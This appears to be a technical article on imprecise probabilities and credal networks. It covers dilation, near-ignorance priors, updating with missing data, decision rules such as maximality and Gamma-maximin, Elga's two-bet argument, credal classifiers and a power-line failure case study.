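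That paper gives dilation as one reason to study other updating rules. One such rule keeps only the members that gave the evidence its highest probability. With the prisoners, "B will live" is most probable when λ is 1, and "C will live" when λ is 0. The rule avoids dilation, but it raises the probability of A's execution from 1/3 to exactly 1/2 whatever the guard says. Someone who follows it would sell a £1 ticket on A's execution for 34p before the guard speaks and buy it back for 49p afterwards, for a certain loss of 15p. Someone whose interval dilates to [0, 1/2] avoids this loss because they would not buy the ticket back at 49p.

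### Is dilation irrational?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows something wrong with imprecise probabilities themselves. In White's puzzle, someone who knows whether a claim is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. They write the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. You have no idea whether the claim is true, so your interval for it is [0, 1]. The coin lands with the claim facing up.

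You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the two must have the same probability. Either the interval for heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to [0, 1], or the interval for the claim shrinks to 1/2. White finds the first option absurd because the coin is fair and you don't know whether the visible statement is true. The same thing would have happened if the denial had landed face up, so you could have predicted your new attitude before the toss. Under the Reflection principle, you should already hold any belief you know you will hold after learning more, so you would have to be completely undecided about a fair coin before anyone tossed it.

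Let q be the claim's probability under one member of the credal set. The claim lands face up if it is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability q/2, or if it is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability (1 − q)/2. The claim therefore lands face up with probability 1/2, and the probability of heads given that it does is q. If the denial lands face up instead, the probability of heads is 1 − q. The interval for the claim itself stays at [0, 1].

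James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, replied that White compares only the intervals. The intervals are the same after both results, but the sets that produce them are mirror images. A member with q = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 if the claim is face up and 0.1 if the denial is. Because you can't be sure which belief you will end up with, Reflection does not require you to adopt one in advance.

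Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler, writing in 2014, trace the apparent paradox to the mistaken assumption that the coin toss, which is independent of the claim, is also independent of which statement lands face up. This second independence holds only for members with q = 1/2. For the others, seeing the claim is evidence for heads if q is above 1/2 and against heads if q is below 1/2. If a modeller has good reason to think that an observation has no bearing on an event, the modeller should build that into the model, and then there is no dilation.

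These replies work well against the charge of absurdity. Hardly anyone would object if someone who is 90 per cent sure of the claim became 90 per cent sure of heads when the claim lands face up. The dilated set contains the updated probabilities of all such people, however sure of the claim they were. Much of the shock comes from starting with total ignorance, because if the interval for the claim had been [0.4, 0.6], the interval for heads would have spread only to the same range.

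Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a result, due to the statistician I. J. Good among others, that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose a ticket for 25p pays £1 if the car is behind the contestant's original door. Before the host opens another door, the ticket has an expected profit of about 8p. Afterwards, the expected profit could be anywhere from −25p to 25p. A contestant who buys only when the lower bound on the expected profit is positive would therefore pay up to 8p not to see the door open. The contestant could avoid this by deciding beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the host does, but would then have to stick to that plan even though the expected profit might now be negative.

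### Why a vacuous prior never narrows

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a batch of pumps is defective and starts with the interval [0, 1] for the probability that it is. A pump from a defective batch is ten times as likely to fail its first test as a pump from a sound one. Three pumps fail. If failures within a batch are independent, the three failures multiply the odds of a defective batch by 1,000.

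This is strong evidence for anyone with a moderate prior. But a prior of one in 100,000 rises only to about one in 100, and the vacuous set includes far lower priors. For any finite number that multiplies the odds, some prior is small enough to cancel it, so the lower bound stays at zero. The upper bound stays at one for the same reason. Excluding priors of exactly zero and one doesn't help, because the set still includes priors arbitrarily close to them. Only evidence that is impossible under one of the hypotheses can move a bound.

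*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) cites a general theorem of Walley's that vacuous beliefs remain vacuous whatever the type and amount of data. The engineer can learn by ruling out extreme opinions at the start. With a prior interval of [0.01, 0.99], the three failures raise the lower bound to 0.91. But the engineer then has to justify 0.01, since starting from 0.001 the same failures would raise the lower bound only to 0.50.

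### Why counts can narrow it

The imprecise Dirichlet model also starts with [0, 1] for the probability that the next marble is red, but its interval narrows after every draw. It can narrow because the model is vacuous about the next marble but not about the proportion of red marbles in the bag, a state Piatti and colleagues call near-ignorance.

Two priors can both give red a probability of 0.001 but respond differently to a red draw. The first puts all its weight on exactly one marble in a thousand being red, so no number of red draws changes the probability. The second, the Dirichlet prior with s = 1, puts nearly all its weight on proportions even closer to zero and spreads a little over larger ones. A red draw is very unlikely from a bag with almost no red marbles, so a single one shifts the weight to the larger proportions and raises the probability of red to about 0.50. The model fixes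 s at a small value, which admits priors of the second kind and excludes the first.

This exclusion amounts to assuming, before any data arrive, that colours tend to repeat. Someone who knew nothing about the bag would have to allow a probability of 1/4 that the next two marbles are red and then blue, since the bag might be half red and half blue. With s = 2, the model's upper probability for this sequence is only 1/6.

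Piatti and colleagues give the mathematical reason learning is possible. The lower bound of zero comes from priors concentrated near a bag with no red marbles. Such a bag has zero probability of producing a red draw, so after one is observed, those priors no longer keep the bound at zero. If such a bag had even a small chance of producing a red draw, the bound would stay at zero.

### Imperfect observations

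That is the situation whenever someone sees a variable only through an imperfect measurement. Piatti and colleagues use a medical test with known error rates. Let θ be the proportion of ill people in a population, a the test's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. A randomly chosen person tests positive with probability

(1 − b) × θ + a × (1 − θ)

If both error rates are above zero, positive and negative results each have a probability above zero for every θ, including θ = 0, where every positive result is a false alarm. Piatti and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the interval for the probability that the next person is ill stays at [0, 1] for any number of tests and any results.

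Suppose 100 people in a row test positive. If the test were perfect, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 would put the probability that the next person is ill between 0.99 and 1. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the probability of 100 false alarms in a population without the disease is 10⁻²⁰⁰. But the model includes priors that give illness an arbitrarily small probability. If that probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰, for example, 100 false alarms are still by far the most likely explanation, so the lower bound is zero.

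The same happens with any false-positive rate above zero, even one in a million. With a single uniform prior, replacing a perfect test with a nearly perfect one would barely change the answer, which is why analysts usually ignore small measurement errors. But with a near-ignorant set of priors, the same replacement changes the answer from near certainty to complete ignorance.

Learning is possible if at least some results are conclusive. A result that only an ill person can get raises the lower probability of illness above zero, and a result that no ill person can get brings the upper probability below one. A test with no false positives but some false negatives can therefore raise the lower probability but never reduce the upper one.

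Piatti and colleagues argue that this casts serious doubt on near-ignorance as a starting point for real statistics, because practically every record could be wrong. They suggest looking for priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. For example, we could require every prior to give illness a probability of at least 0.01. With s = 1 and error rates of 1 per cent, a single positive test then raises the lower bound from 0.01 to about 0.26. The drawback is that someone must choose the limit, and the imprecise Dirichlet model was meant to avoid such choices. If an analyst instead keeps the usual formula and treats the records as perfect, the narrow intervals it gives depend on that assumption.

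### When an observation is missing

A network for medical diagnosis may have dozens of variables, and a doctor will rarely know them all. The usual practice is to condition on the known values and sum over the rest. De Cooman and Zaffalon show how this can go wrong, using the example of a disease that affects 1 per cent of patients and a test that is always right. If a patient's result is missing, the usual method leaves the probability of no disease at 0.99. But the patient is certainly ill if the laboratory loses only positive results, and certainly healthy if it loses only negative ones.

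The usual method is correct if values are *missing at random*, meaning that the probability that a value is missing does not depend on what the value is. This assumption can fail in an exit poll. Suppose two candidates each get half the votes, but 20 per cent of the first candidate's voters and 60 per cent of the second's refuse to tell the pollster how they voted. Someone who refuses voted for the second candidate with probability 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. Treating refusals as missing at random would leave this probability at 0.5.

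Medical records have a similar bias. De Cooman and Zaffalon cite work by Peot and Shachter, who found that patients tend to report symptoms they have rather than ones they lack, and that doctors also tend to ask about symptoms the patient has. A symptom that nobody mentioned is therefore more likely to be absent. Analysts usually can't tell from incomplete data whether values are missing at random, because a test would require the missing values.

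The guard's answer to prisoner A is also an incomplete observation, since it narrows three possibilities to two. A more general version of missing at random, called *coarsening at random*, requires the guard to be as likely to say "B will live" when A is to be executed as when C is. The guard must say "B will live" when C is to be executed, so λ must be 1. The same requirement for "C will live" means that λ must be 0, so no guard can satisfy both.

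### The conservative updating rule

De Cooman and Zaffalon propose a rule for cases where nothing is known about why values are missing. It is to fill in the missing values in every possible way, compute the probability of the query for each, and report the smallest and largest results. If e stands for the known values and r for one way of filling in the rest, then

lower P(A | e, rest missing) = the smallest lower P(A | e, r) over all r

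The rule follows from a vacuous model of how values go missing, which assumes nothing about the process. For any r, the values might go missing only when they equal r, and then their absence would imply that they equal r. In a Bayesian network, each P(A | e, r) is a single number, but the result is usually still an interval because that number varies with r. In a credal network, the imprecision in the tables widens the interval further.

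This derivation needs regular extension, because under natural extension the answer would always be vacuous. It also assumes that if all the values were known, the fact that some had been missing would add no information about the query. If a missing value is informative in this way, for example because only very sick patients skip a test, De Cooman and Zaffalon recommend adding a variable for whether it is missing.

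They apply the rule to Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease. A smoker has an abnormal X-ray, but nobody has recorded whether the patient has tuberculosis, bronchitis or shortness of breath, or has visited Asia. The usual method gives lung cancer a probability of 0.65. The conservative rule gives [0.10, 0.94]. (The paper puts the upper bound at 0.934, but its own odds of 686 to 45 give 0.938.)

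The lower bound comes from assuming that the patient has tuberculosis, which would explain the X-ray and leave only the 10 per cent risk of cancer that all smokers have in this network. The upper bound comes from assuming shortness of breath without tuberculosis or bronchitis, which leaves cancer as the most likely cause. The rule does not take into account how likely either assumption is, even though tuberculosis has a probability of only about 7 per cent given the X-ray and the smoking.

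The interval is so wide because the rule allows for every reason values might be missing, including some that the doctor could rule out. De Cooman and Zaffalon concede that the rule is much too weak for a variable that is always missing. Its absence gives no information about its value, so summing over it is correct. They suggest dividing the variables into those that are missing at random and those that might not be.

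Suppose the clinic never tests for tuberculosis or asks about travel, but sometimes records bronchitis and shortness of breath. We can then sum over the first two variables and apply the conservative rule only to the others. With the same patient records, knowing how the clinic collects them narrows the interval for lung cancer from [0.10, 0.94] to [0.41, 0.86].

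## Choosing and classifying with bounds

A doctor who puts the probability of lung cancer between 0.41 and 0.86 still has to decide whether to treat the patient. With an exact probability, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected gain. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected gains, and where the ranges overlap, the best option may depend on which member of the set is used. Several rules exist for such cases, and they don't always give the same answer.

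### Four decision rules

In the earlier pump example, the two experts' credal set over the states failed, worn and sound has extreme points (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Suppose an engineer has to name the pump's state and gains 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected gain from naming a state is then its probability.

Interval dominance rejects an option if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some other option. The best lower expectation here is 0.3, for "worn". The upper expectation of "sound" is also 0.3, so "sound" survives, though only through a tie. (If Expert 1 moved 0.01 from "worn" to "sound", the two intervals would overlap properly.)

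Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected gain under every member of the set. "Worn" has a higher expected gain than "sound" under every member of this set, so maximality rejects "sound". Interval dominance does not reject it, because it compares Expert 1's figure for "worn" with Expert 2's figure for "sound", although neither expert holds both opinions.

E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one member of the set. It keeps "failed", which is best for Expert 1, and "worn", which is best for Expert 2, and drops "sound", which is best for neither. Gamma-maximin takes the option with the highest lower expectation. Here that is "worn", because its probability is never below 0.3, while the other two can fall to 0.2. Unlike the other rules, gamma-maximin nearly always picks a single option.

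### A sure gain that is never the best choice

Maximality and E-admissibility agree in that example, but they can select different options when there are three or more to choose from. Suppose the probability of A lies in [0.3, 0.7] and someone can choose one of three options: a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, a ticket that pays 1 if A is false, or 0.45 for certain.

Gamma-maximin chooses the certain 0.45, because either ticket could be worth as little as 0.3. Maximality keeps all three options, since neither ticket is worth more than 0.45 under every member of the set. The certain 0.45 is not E-admissible, however, because the first ticket is worth at least 0.5 if A has a probability of one half or more, and the second is worth more than 0.5 otherwise.

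Tossing a fair coin to choose between the tickets gives an expected gain of 0.5, whatever the probability of A. If a coin toss is allowed, it beats the sure gain of 0.45 under every distribution in the set, so maximality rejects the sure gain too.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) makes the same point with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

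| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance, maximality, Gamma-maximin |
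| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

Interval dominance does not rule out Bet 6, because it could be worth 2.78, but Bet 1 is worth more than Bet 6 under every permitted probability. Taking Bet 2 with probability 20 per cent and Bet 3 with probability 80 per cent gives an expected 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so there is little reason to choose Bet 5, the sure gain, if randomising is possible.

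Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, and that interval dominance never eliminates a maximal option. A Gamma-maximin option is always maximal but, as Bet 5 shows, need not be E-admissible. Maximality and E-admissibility select the same options when there are only two options or when the chooser can randomise freely.

Walley and Levi disagree about whether people can usually randomise. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that they can, which would make the difference between the two rules unimportant. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, replies that randomised options are the exception, and that if they always had to be available, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

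Levi's case against maximality uses two gambles, one on a hypothesis and one against it. Each wins $55 or loses $45, and the probability of the hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1. Declining both gambles is never best, because one of them always has an expected gain of at least $5. If the stakes are reversed, so that each gamble wins $45 or loses $55, declining both is best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. Under maximality, all three options are acceptable in both versions, because neither option in any pair has the higher expected gain at every probability. Declining is E-admissible only in the second version.

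Choices based on E-admissibility can look inconsistent. In the first version, declining is acceptable when either gamble is offered alone, but unacceptable when both are offered. Levi sees nothing irrational in this, because someone with indeterminate probabilities need not have a single ranking of all the options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, in favour of E-admissibility, that comparing options in pairs can fail to identify those that are best under some member of the credal set. This can happen when the set does not include its boundary, even if the chooser can randomise.

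The amount of computation can also influence the choice of rule. With n options, interval dominance needs 2n lower and upper expectations, whereas maximality needs n² − n. For twenty options, that is 40 versus 380. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first to remove the clearly worse options. But in problems with several decisions in a row, interval dominance prevents the use of dynamic programming, the usual shortcut of solving the last decision first, which makes the other two rules more attractive.

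### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule of this kind can be right, because a perfectly rational person would have exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

1. Someone learns in advance that they will be offered Bet A and then, immediately after deciding on it, Bet B. Their opinion about H does not change in between, and they care only about money, with each dollar worth the same to them.
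2. A perfectly rational person in this position accepts at least one bet, because refusing both brings nothing and accepting both brings $5 whatever happens.
3. If a perfectly rational person can have imprecise probabilities, there must be a good account of how those probabilities guide choices.
4. Every such account either allows the person to refuse both bets or is unacceptable for another reason.

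Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities. This conclusion still allows two rational people to reach different exact probabilities from the same evidence.

Someone with an exact probability p for H automatically satisfies the second premise. Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and Bet B has an expected gain of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4, so at least one bet is always worth accepting.

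If the person's interval for H is [0.1, 0.8], the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for Bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for Bet B. Treating each bet as optional seems natural, but it allows the person to refuse both. Elga shows that a family of rules, including those of Levi and Walley, permits this.

The fourth premise also has to cover rules that forbid refusing both bets. One such rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, which would make a ticket that pays $100 if H is true worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it is also too vague to justify an exact price.

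A worse problem with the midpoint rule is that the resulting bets may not match any exact probabilities. Elga (2012) credits this point to Sarah Moss in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. For the engineer who had inspected eight pumps, the midpoints of the intervals for "failed", "worn" and "sound" are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so anyone who bets on all three states at these prices is sure to lose money.

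Elga considers three more ways out:

- **Narrowing.** Refusing Bet A could narrow the interval for H from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.6, 0.8], which would make Bet B attractive. But then someone who happened to put on a poncho would have to become more confident of rain, without any new evidence about the weather.
- **Planning.** Someone who refuses Bet A could also form a plan to accept Bet B, and keep to it. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. If she refuses Bet A, the plan requires her to accept Bet B, but if nobody had offered her Bet A, she could refuse Bet B. The consequences of refusing Bet B are the same in both cases, so Elga thinks rationality can't treat them differently.
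- **Judging sequences.** Each refusal could be rational by itself while the pair of refusals is irrational. Elga rejects this for the same reason as planning.

### Replies to Elga

Levi denies the second premise. He says that a person with indeterminate probabilities need not use the same distribution for both decisions, and that requiring this would make people's judgements too rigid over time. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

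Another reply is that the person should compare whole plans at the start. There are four of them.

| Plan | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 |
| Accept only A | −$10 | $15 |
| Accept only B | $15 | −$10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

All four decision rules reject "refuse both", because "accept both" is better whatever happens. The problem arises only when someone treats the second bet as a fresh decision. Once Sally has refused Bet A, she can no longer get the guaranteed $5 and can only choose between Bet B and nothing. With her wide interval, neither is clearly better. If she made a mistake, it was refusing Bet A without being sure that she would accept Bet B. Resolute choice theorists argue that she should keep to her plan because people who do so tend to get more of what they want. Elga replies that it is mysterious why breaking a plan should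 count against Sally if she loses nothing she cares about by doing so.

Gamma-maximin needs no such commitment. Its user can reason backwards from the second bet. If she has accepted Bet A, she will accept Bet B, because accepting secures $5, while refusing leaves her with an expected gain that could be as low as −$5. If she has refused Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because its expected gain could be as low as −$7.50, and she will end up with nothing. Foreseeing this, she accepts both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule against Elga, who concedes in the errata that his argument does not work against it.

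The errata also mention a drawback of Gamma-maximin, that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. The contestant described earlier, for example, would pay not to see a door open, because opening it dilates a probability. Many people find such advice strange, even though the rule passes Elga's test.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues instead that the problem disappears if imprecise belief is a form of vagueness, like the lack of a sharp line between a heap and a few grains.

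How much Elga's argument matters for credal networks depends on what their bounds mean. His conclusion is about perfectly rational people, and he accepts in a footnote that rules such as Gamma-maximin may still be good advice for everyone else. A modeller who uses intervals because data or time ran out can therefore agree with him. The argument does challenge Walley's view that imprecise probabilities can be the ideal response to scarce evidence. The two bets also give anyone who acts on bounds a good reason to assess connected decisions together.

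### Classifiers that can return several classes

A classifier assigns an object to one of several classes based on its features, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from symptoms. The naive Bayes classifier uses a network in which the class is the only parent of every feature, and it returns the most probable class. A credal classifier may return several classes. The naive credal classifier keeps the same graph, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to learn a set of distributions from the data, and returns every maximal class. With two classes, it returns both if the probability interval for either contains one half.

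A credal classifier returns both classes when its bounds don't settle which is more probable, which is different from returning both when their probabilities are close. Suppose two of three similar past patients were ill. A single Dirichlet prior with a weight of 1 on each class puts the probability of illness at 0.60, while the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives [0.40, 0.80], so a credal classifier would return both classes. If 520 of 1,000 similar patients were ill, the single prior gives 0.52 and the interval is [0.519, 0.521]. The credal classifier then returns only "ill", although the single probability is closer to one half than in the first case.

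In *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, Corani and Zaffalon (2008) tested a version that also handles missing values. By default it considers every way of filling them in, both in the training records and in the new case. An analyst who thinks a feature's values are missing at random can set the classifier to ignore the gaps instead.

The experiments used 18 public data sets, with half of each for training the classifiers and the other half for testing them. In one set of tests, each feature value had a 5 per cent chance of being deleted. Naive Bayes was right in 80.5 per cent of all cases. The table separates the cases where the credal classifier returned a single class from the rest.

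| | Gaps treated as random | Every filling considered |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with one class returned | 91% | 33% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on those cases | 83% | 92% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on the rest | 48% | 74% |
| Average number of classes returned on the rest | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Returned set contains the true class | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows cover only the data sets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 classes on average. When the credal classifier returned one class, it was almost always the one naive Bayes chose, so the second row gives the accuracy of both.

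In every data set, and under every way of deleting values, naive Bayes was less accurate on the cases where the credal classifier did not give a single class. Its overall accuracy of about 80 per cent included a group of cases where it was wrong more often than right. The credal classifier identified these cases without knowing their true classes.

Considering every way of filling in the missing values was too cautious here. The classifier returned several classes in two thirds of cases, and naive Bayes classified about three quarters of those correctly. When Corani and Zaffalon deleted values selectively, so that only half of a feature's possible values could go missing, the classifier returned a single class in 49 per cent of cases, and naive Bayes still classified about 71 per cent of the rest correctly. They had deliberately kept these deletion processes simple. In another example with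 a more elaborate process, naive Bayes was completely unreliable on the cases where the classifier returned several classes, and testing it on the available records did not reveal this. Corani and Zaffalon therefore recommend using any outside knowledge about why values are missing.

Distrusting naive Bayes whenever its own probability is close to one half would not give the same benefit, because no single cut-off would match the credal classifier's behaviour on both of the data sets described here. Corani and Zaffalon used a two-class data set called spect, training on 67 cases, testing on 200 and repeating the deletion of values 100 times. Whenever naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability below 75 per cent, the credal classifier returned both classes, and naive Bayes did no better than a coin toss on these cases. Some of naive Bayes's higher-probability answers were also unreliable,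 and the credal classifier returned both classes for many of these too. On a larger data set with 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier returned a single class in about 40 per cent of the cases where naive Bayes gave its chosen class a probability between 50 and 55 per cent.

### Scoring a set of classes fairly

The 84 per cent in the table can't be compared directly with naive Bayes's 48 per cent, because an answer with two or three classes has more chances to be right. A classifier that always returned every class would never be wrong. Discounted accuracy corrects for this by giving an answer with k classes a score of 1/k if it contains the true class, and 0 otherwise.

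Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derive this score from a betting game. A bookmaker pays 1 for the correct class but accepts bets on only one class at a time. A credal classifier that has returned k classes can pick each of them with probability 1/k. If the true class is among them, the expected payment is 1/k whichever class it is. Any other way of picking gives at least one class less than a 1/k chance, and would earn less if that class were the true one. So 1/k is the most the classifier can guarantee.

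Discounted accuracy scores a returned set of classes as a random guess from that set. If naive Bayes always chooses a class from the set, it therefore scores higher whenever its choices are even slightly better than random. The score also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Zaffalon and colleagues compare two doctors who can't tell two diseases apart. One always answers "either", and the other names one at random. Both score 0.5 on average, but a patient would rather hear the first answer.

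Zaffalon and colleagues explain the preference for the first doctor by risk aversion. The first doctor scores 0.5 every time, while the second scores 0 or 1 unpredictably. A person who dislikes that variability gives a guaranteed score of 0.5 a utility above 0.5. They think a utility between 0.6 and 0.8 is reasonable, and use 0.65.

With two classes, the credal classifier then scores higher exactly when, on the cases where it returns both classes, naive Bayes's accuracy is below this utility. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its results follow the correct one.) Zaffalon and colleagues tested this on small samples from kr-kp, a data set of 3,200 chess positions, with 100 training sets of each size.

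| Training cases | One class returned | Naive Bayes accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 59% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 29% | 64% |
| 50 | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 78% | 60% |
| 150 | 85% | 59% |

Plain discounted accuracy values the answer "both classes" at 0.5, and by that measure naive Bayes scores higher in every row. When the answer is valued at 0.65, the credal classifier scores higher in every row except one, where they tie. At 0.60, naive Bayes scores higher with 10, 20 and 50 training cases and slightly lower with 5 and 150. Which classifier is better therefore depends on how much a "both classes" answer is worth to the people using it. A hospital that can order another test might value it highly.

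In experiments with artificial data, the credal classifier became better at identifying doubtful cases as the training set grew. With 25 training cases, it returned both classes 20 per cent of the time, and naive Bayes was right in 64 per cent of those cases. With 100 training cases, it returned both classes only 4 per cent of the time, and naive Bayes's accuracy on those cases fell to 54 per cent, close to guessing.

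The value of steady scores also depends on how many predictions are judged together. A patient cares about one diagnosis, but an online trader making many transactions a day can accept some losses. Zaffalon and colleagues show that for two common utility functions, the advantage of always answering "either" over guessing at random shrinks towards zero as the number of predictions grows. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) also leaves part of the scoring to the user, who can adjust the balance between accuracy and precision. The framework covers single predictions, predicted distributions and credal sets.

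### When the system has to commit itself

Some systems must act on a single prediction. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give a rule for turning a credal set into one distribution when large losses matter most. Their method builds the credal set from the training examples most similar to the new case, and the set is wider when there are few similar examples. The method then applies Gamma-maximin to the part of each loss that exceeds a threshold.

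Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are known to be 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave the class that occurs. If all losses count, the best forecast is the true probabilities, (0.8, 0.2). If only the part of a loss above 0.5 counts, the best forecast is about (0.61, 0.39). Giving the likely class a probability of about 0.61 is just enough to keep its loss at the threshold, and giving the remaining 0.39 to the unlikely class reduces the large loss if that class occurs.

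When the true probabilities are known only to lie in a credal set, the rule picks the forecast whose expected excess loss is smallest in the worst case. If the threshold is so low that every loss exceeds it, the rule becomes ordinary Gamma-maximin. For the logarithmic loss, it then picks the member of the credal set with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. For the two pump experts, that member is about (0.345, 0.403, 0.252), close to an even mixture of their opinions.

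Löhr and colleagues report that the method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and lost little average performance. Their experiments covered classification, test data that differed from the training data, and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. However, the method's final forecast doesn't show whether the credal set behind it was narrow or wide.

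## Applications with scarce data and expert judgement

Power companies often treat a transmission line's failure rate as constant and estimate it from long-run averages. This works for planning years ahead, but not for deciding what to do in the hour before a storm. Yang and colleagues built a credal network for these short-term decisions and published enough of its numbers for a reader to repeat the whole calculation.

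### Forty failures on two power lines

The data are 40 failures on two lines in the same region, one five years old and the other ten. One variable in the network records whether a line fails in a given hour, and six others describe the operating conditions: temperature, wind, rain, lightning, load, and snow or ice. Arrows run from failure to all six conditions, from temperature to rain and to snow, and from rain to lightning. The arrows run from failure to weather, rather than from cause to effect, because the records show what the weather was like when a line failed, and Bayes' rule can turn that into the probability of a failure in that weather.

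Over three years the newer line failed 0.00027 times per hour, or about once in 3,700 hours. Suppose a thunderstorm will arrive in the next hour, with a temperature of 30°C and wind of 48 km/h, while the line runs at 95 per cent load. The table compares how common each condition was among the failures with how common it is in hours without a failure. The intervals come from the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1.

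| Condition | Failures with it | Probability given a failure | Probability given no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 26°C | 21 of 40 | [0.51, 0.54] | 0.23 |
| Wind above 40 km/h | 28 of 40 | [0.68, 0.71] | 0.18 |
| Rain, if above 26°C | 16 of 21 | [0.73, 0.77] | 0.21 |
| Lightning, if raining | 16 of 26 | [0.59, 0.63] | 0.33 |
| Load above 80% | 18 of 40 | [0.44, 0.46] | 0.33 |
| No snow or ice, if above 26°C | 21 of 21 | [0.95, 1] | 1 |

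Each interval belongs to a credal set. Temperature has three values, so its credal set is a small triangle. Each corner assigns the model's one unseen failure to cold, mild or hot weather. At the joint level, the bounds are the lowest and highest values given by any Bayesian network that these credal sets allow.

As with the X0 network earlier, the calculation is easiest in odds. The upper ends of the intervals multiply to 0.0856, and the no-failure probabilities multiply to 0.00095, so the storm raises the odds of a failure by a factor of about 90. The odds start at 0.00027, which gives an upper probability of 0.0238. The published lower probability is 0.0185, so the line would fail about once in every 42 to 54 such hours.

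For comparison, Yang and colleagues also ran an exact Bayesian network with two sets of prior weights. The first gave hot weather a weight of 0.6, and the second gave it 0.3. The results were 0.0219 and 0.0205, both inside the credal network's interval.

Adding one more failure in exactly this storm would give the upper bound. No single extra failure gives the lower bound, because it would have to occur in cooler weather for the temperature row, in hot, dry weather for the rain row, and in rain without lightning for the lightning row. The extra failure can differ between rows because this is the local version of the imprecise Dirichlet model.

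In mild weather, with a temperature of 15°C, light wind, a low load and no rain, lightning or snow, the two Bayesian answers are 0.0000116 and 0.0000130, and the credal network gives [0.0000089, 0.0000194]. The upper bound is 2.2 times the lower one, compared with 1.3 times in the storm. Only two of the failures happened in dry weather between 4 and 26°C, so the interval for "no rain" is [0.25, 0.38]. The storm's lower bound is still more than 900 times the upper bound for mild weather, so an operator who only needs to know which hours are dangerous can ignore the imprecision.

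For the older line, Yang and colleagues also considered the same storm with uncertain wind, which had a 70 per cent chance of being strong and a 30 per cent chance of being moderate. They computed bounds for each case and averaged them with those weights, which gave [0.0205, 0.0265]. The upper bound is slightly too high because the calculation assigns the wind row's one unseen failure to strong wind in one case and to moderate wind in the other. Assigning it to the same wind strength in both cases gives 0.0263.

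### A discrepancy over snow

The published lower bound for the storm does not follow from the published intervals. The published value, 0.0185, requires the probability of "no snow or ice" to be exactly 1. With the lower end of its interval, 21/22, the bound is 0.0177. The mild-weather bound has the same problem and falls from 0.0000089 to 0.0000078 when corrected.

The published figure is arguably better for the storm. Snow can't fall at 30°C, but the imprecise Dirichlet model treats the 21 snow-free failures in hot weather as a sample that might have included snow. An analyst can reasonably set the probability of no snow in that row to exactly 1. The corrected bound should stand in the mild case, however, because Yang and colleagues' table gives snow or ice a probability of 1 per cent in failure-free hours between 4 and 26°C.

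### The numbers that stay exact

Yang and colleagues conclude that their approach can "eliminate the subjectivity caused by the prior weight assignment". Their evidence is that the Bayesian answers always fall inside the credal interval. They must, because the imprecise Dirichlet model allows every way of dividing a total weight of s = 1 among the values of a variable. The model removes the need to choose how to divide the weight, but the total must still be chosen. With s = 2, the storm interval would be [0.0146, 0.0260], nearly twice as wide as the corrected interval for s = 1.

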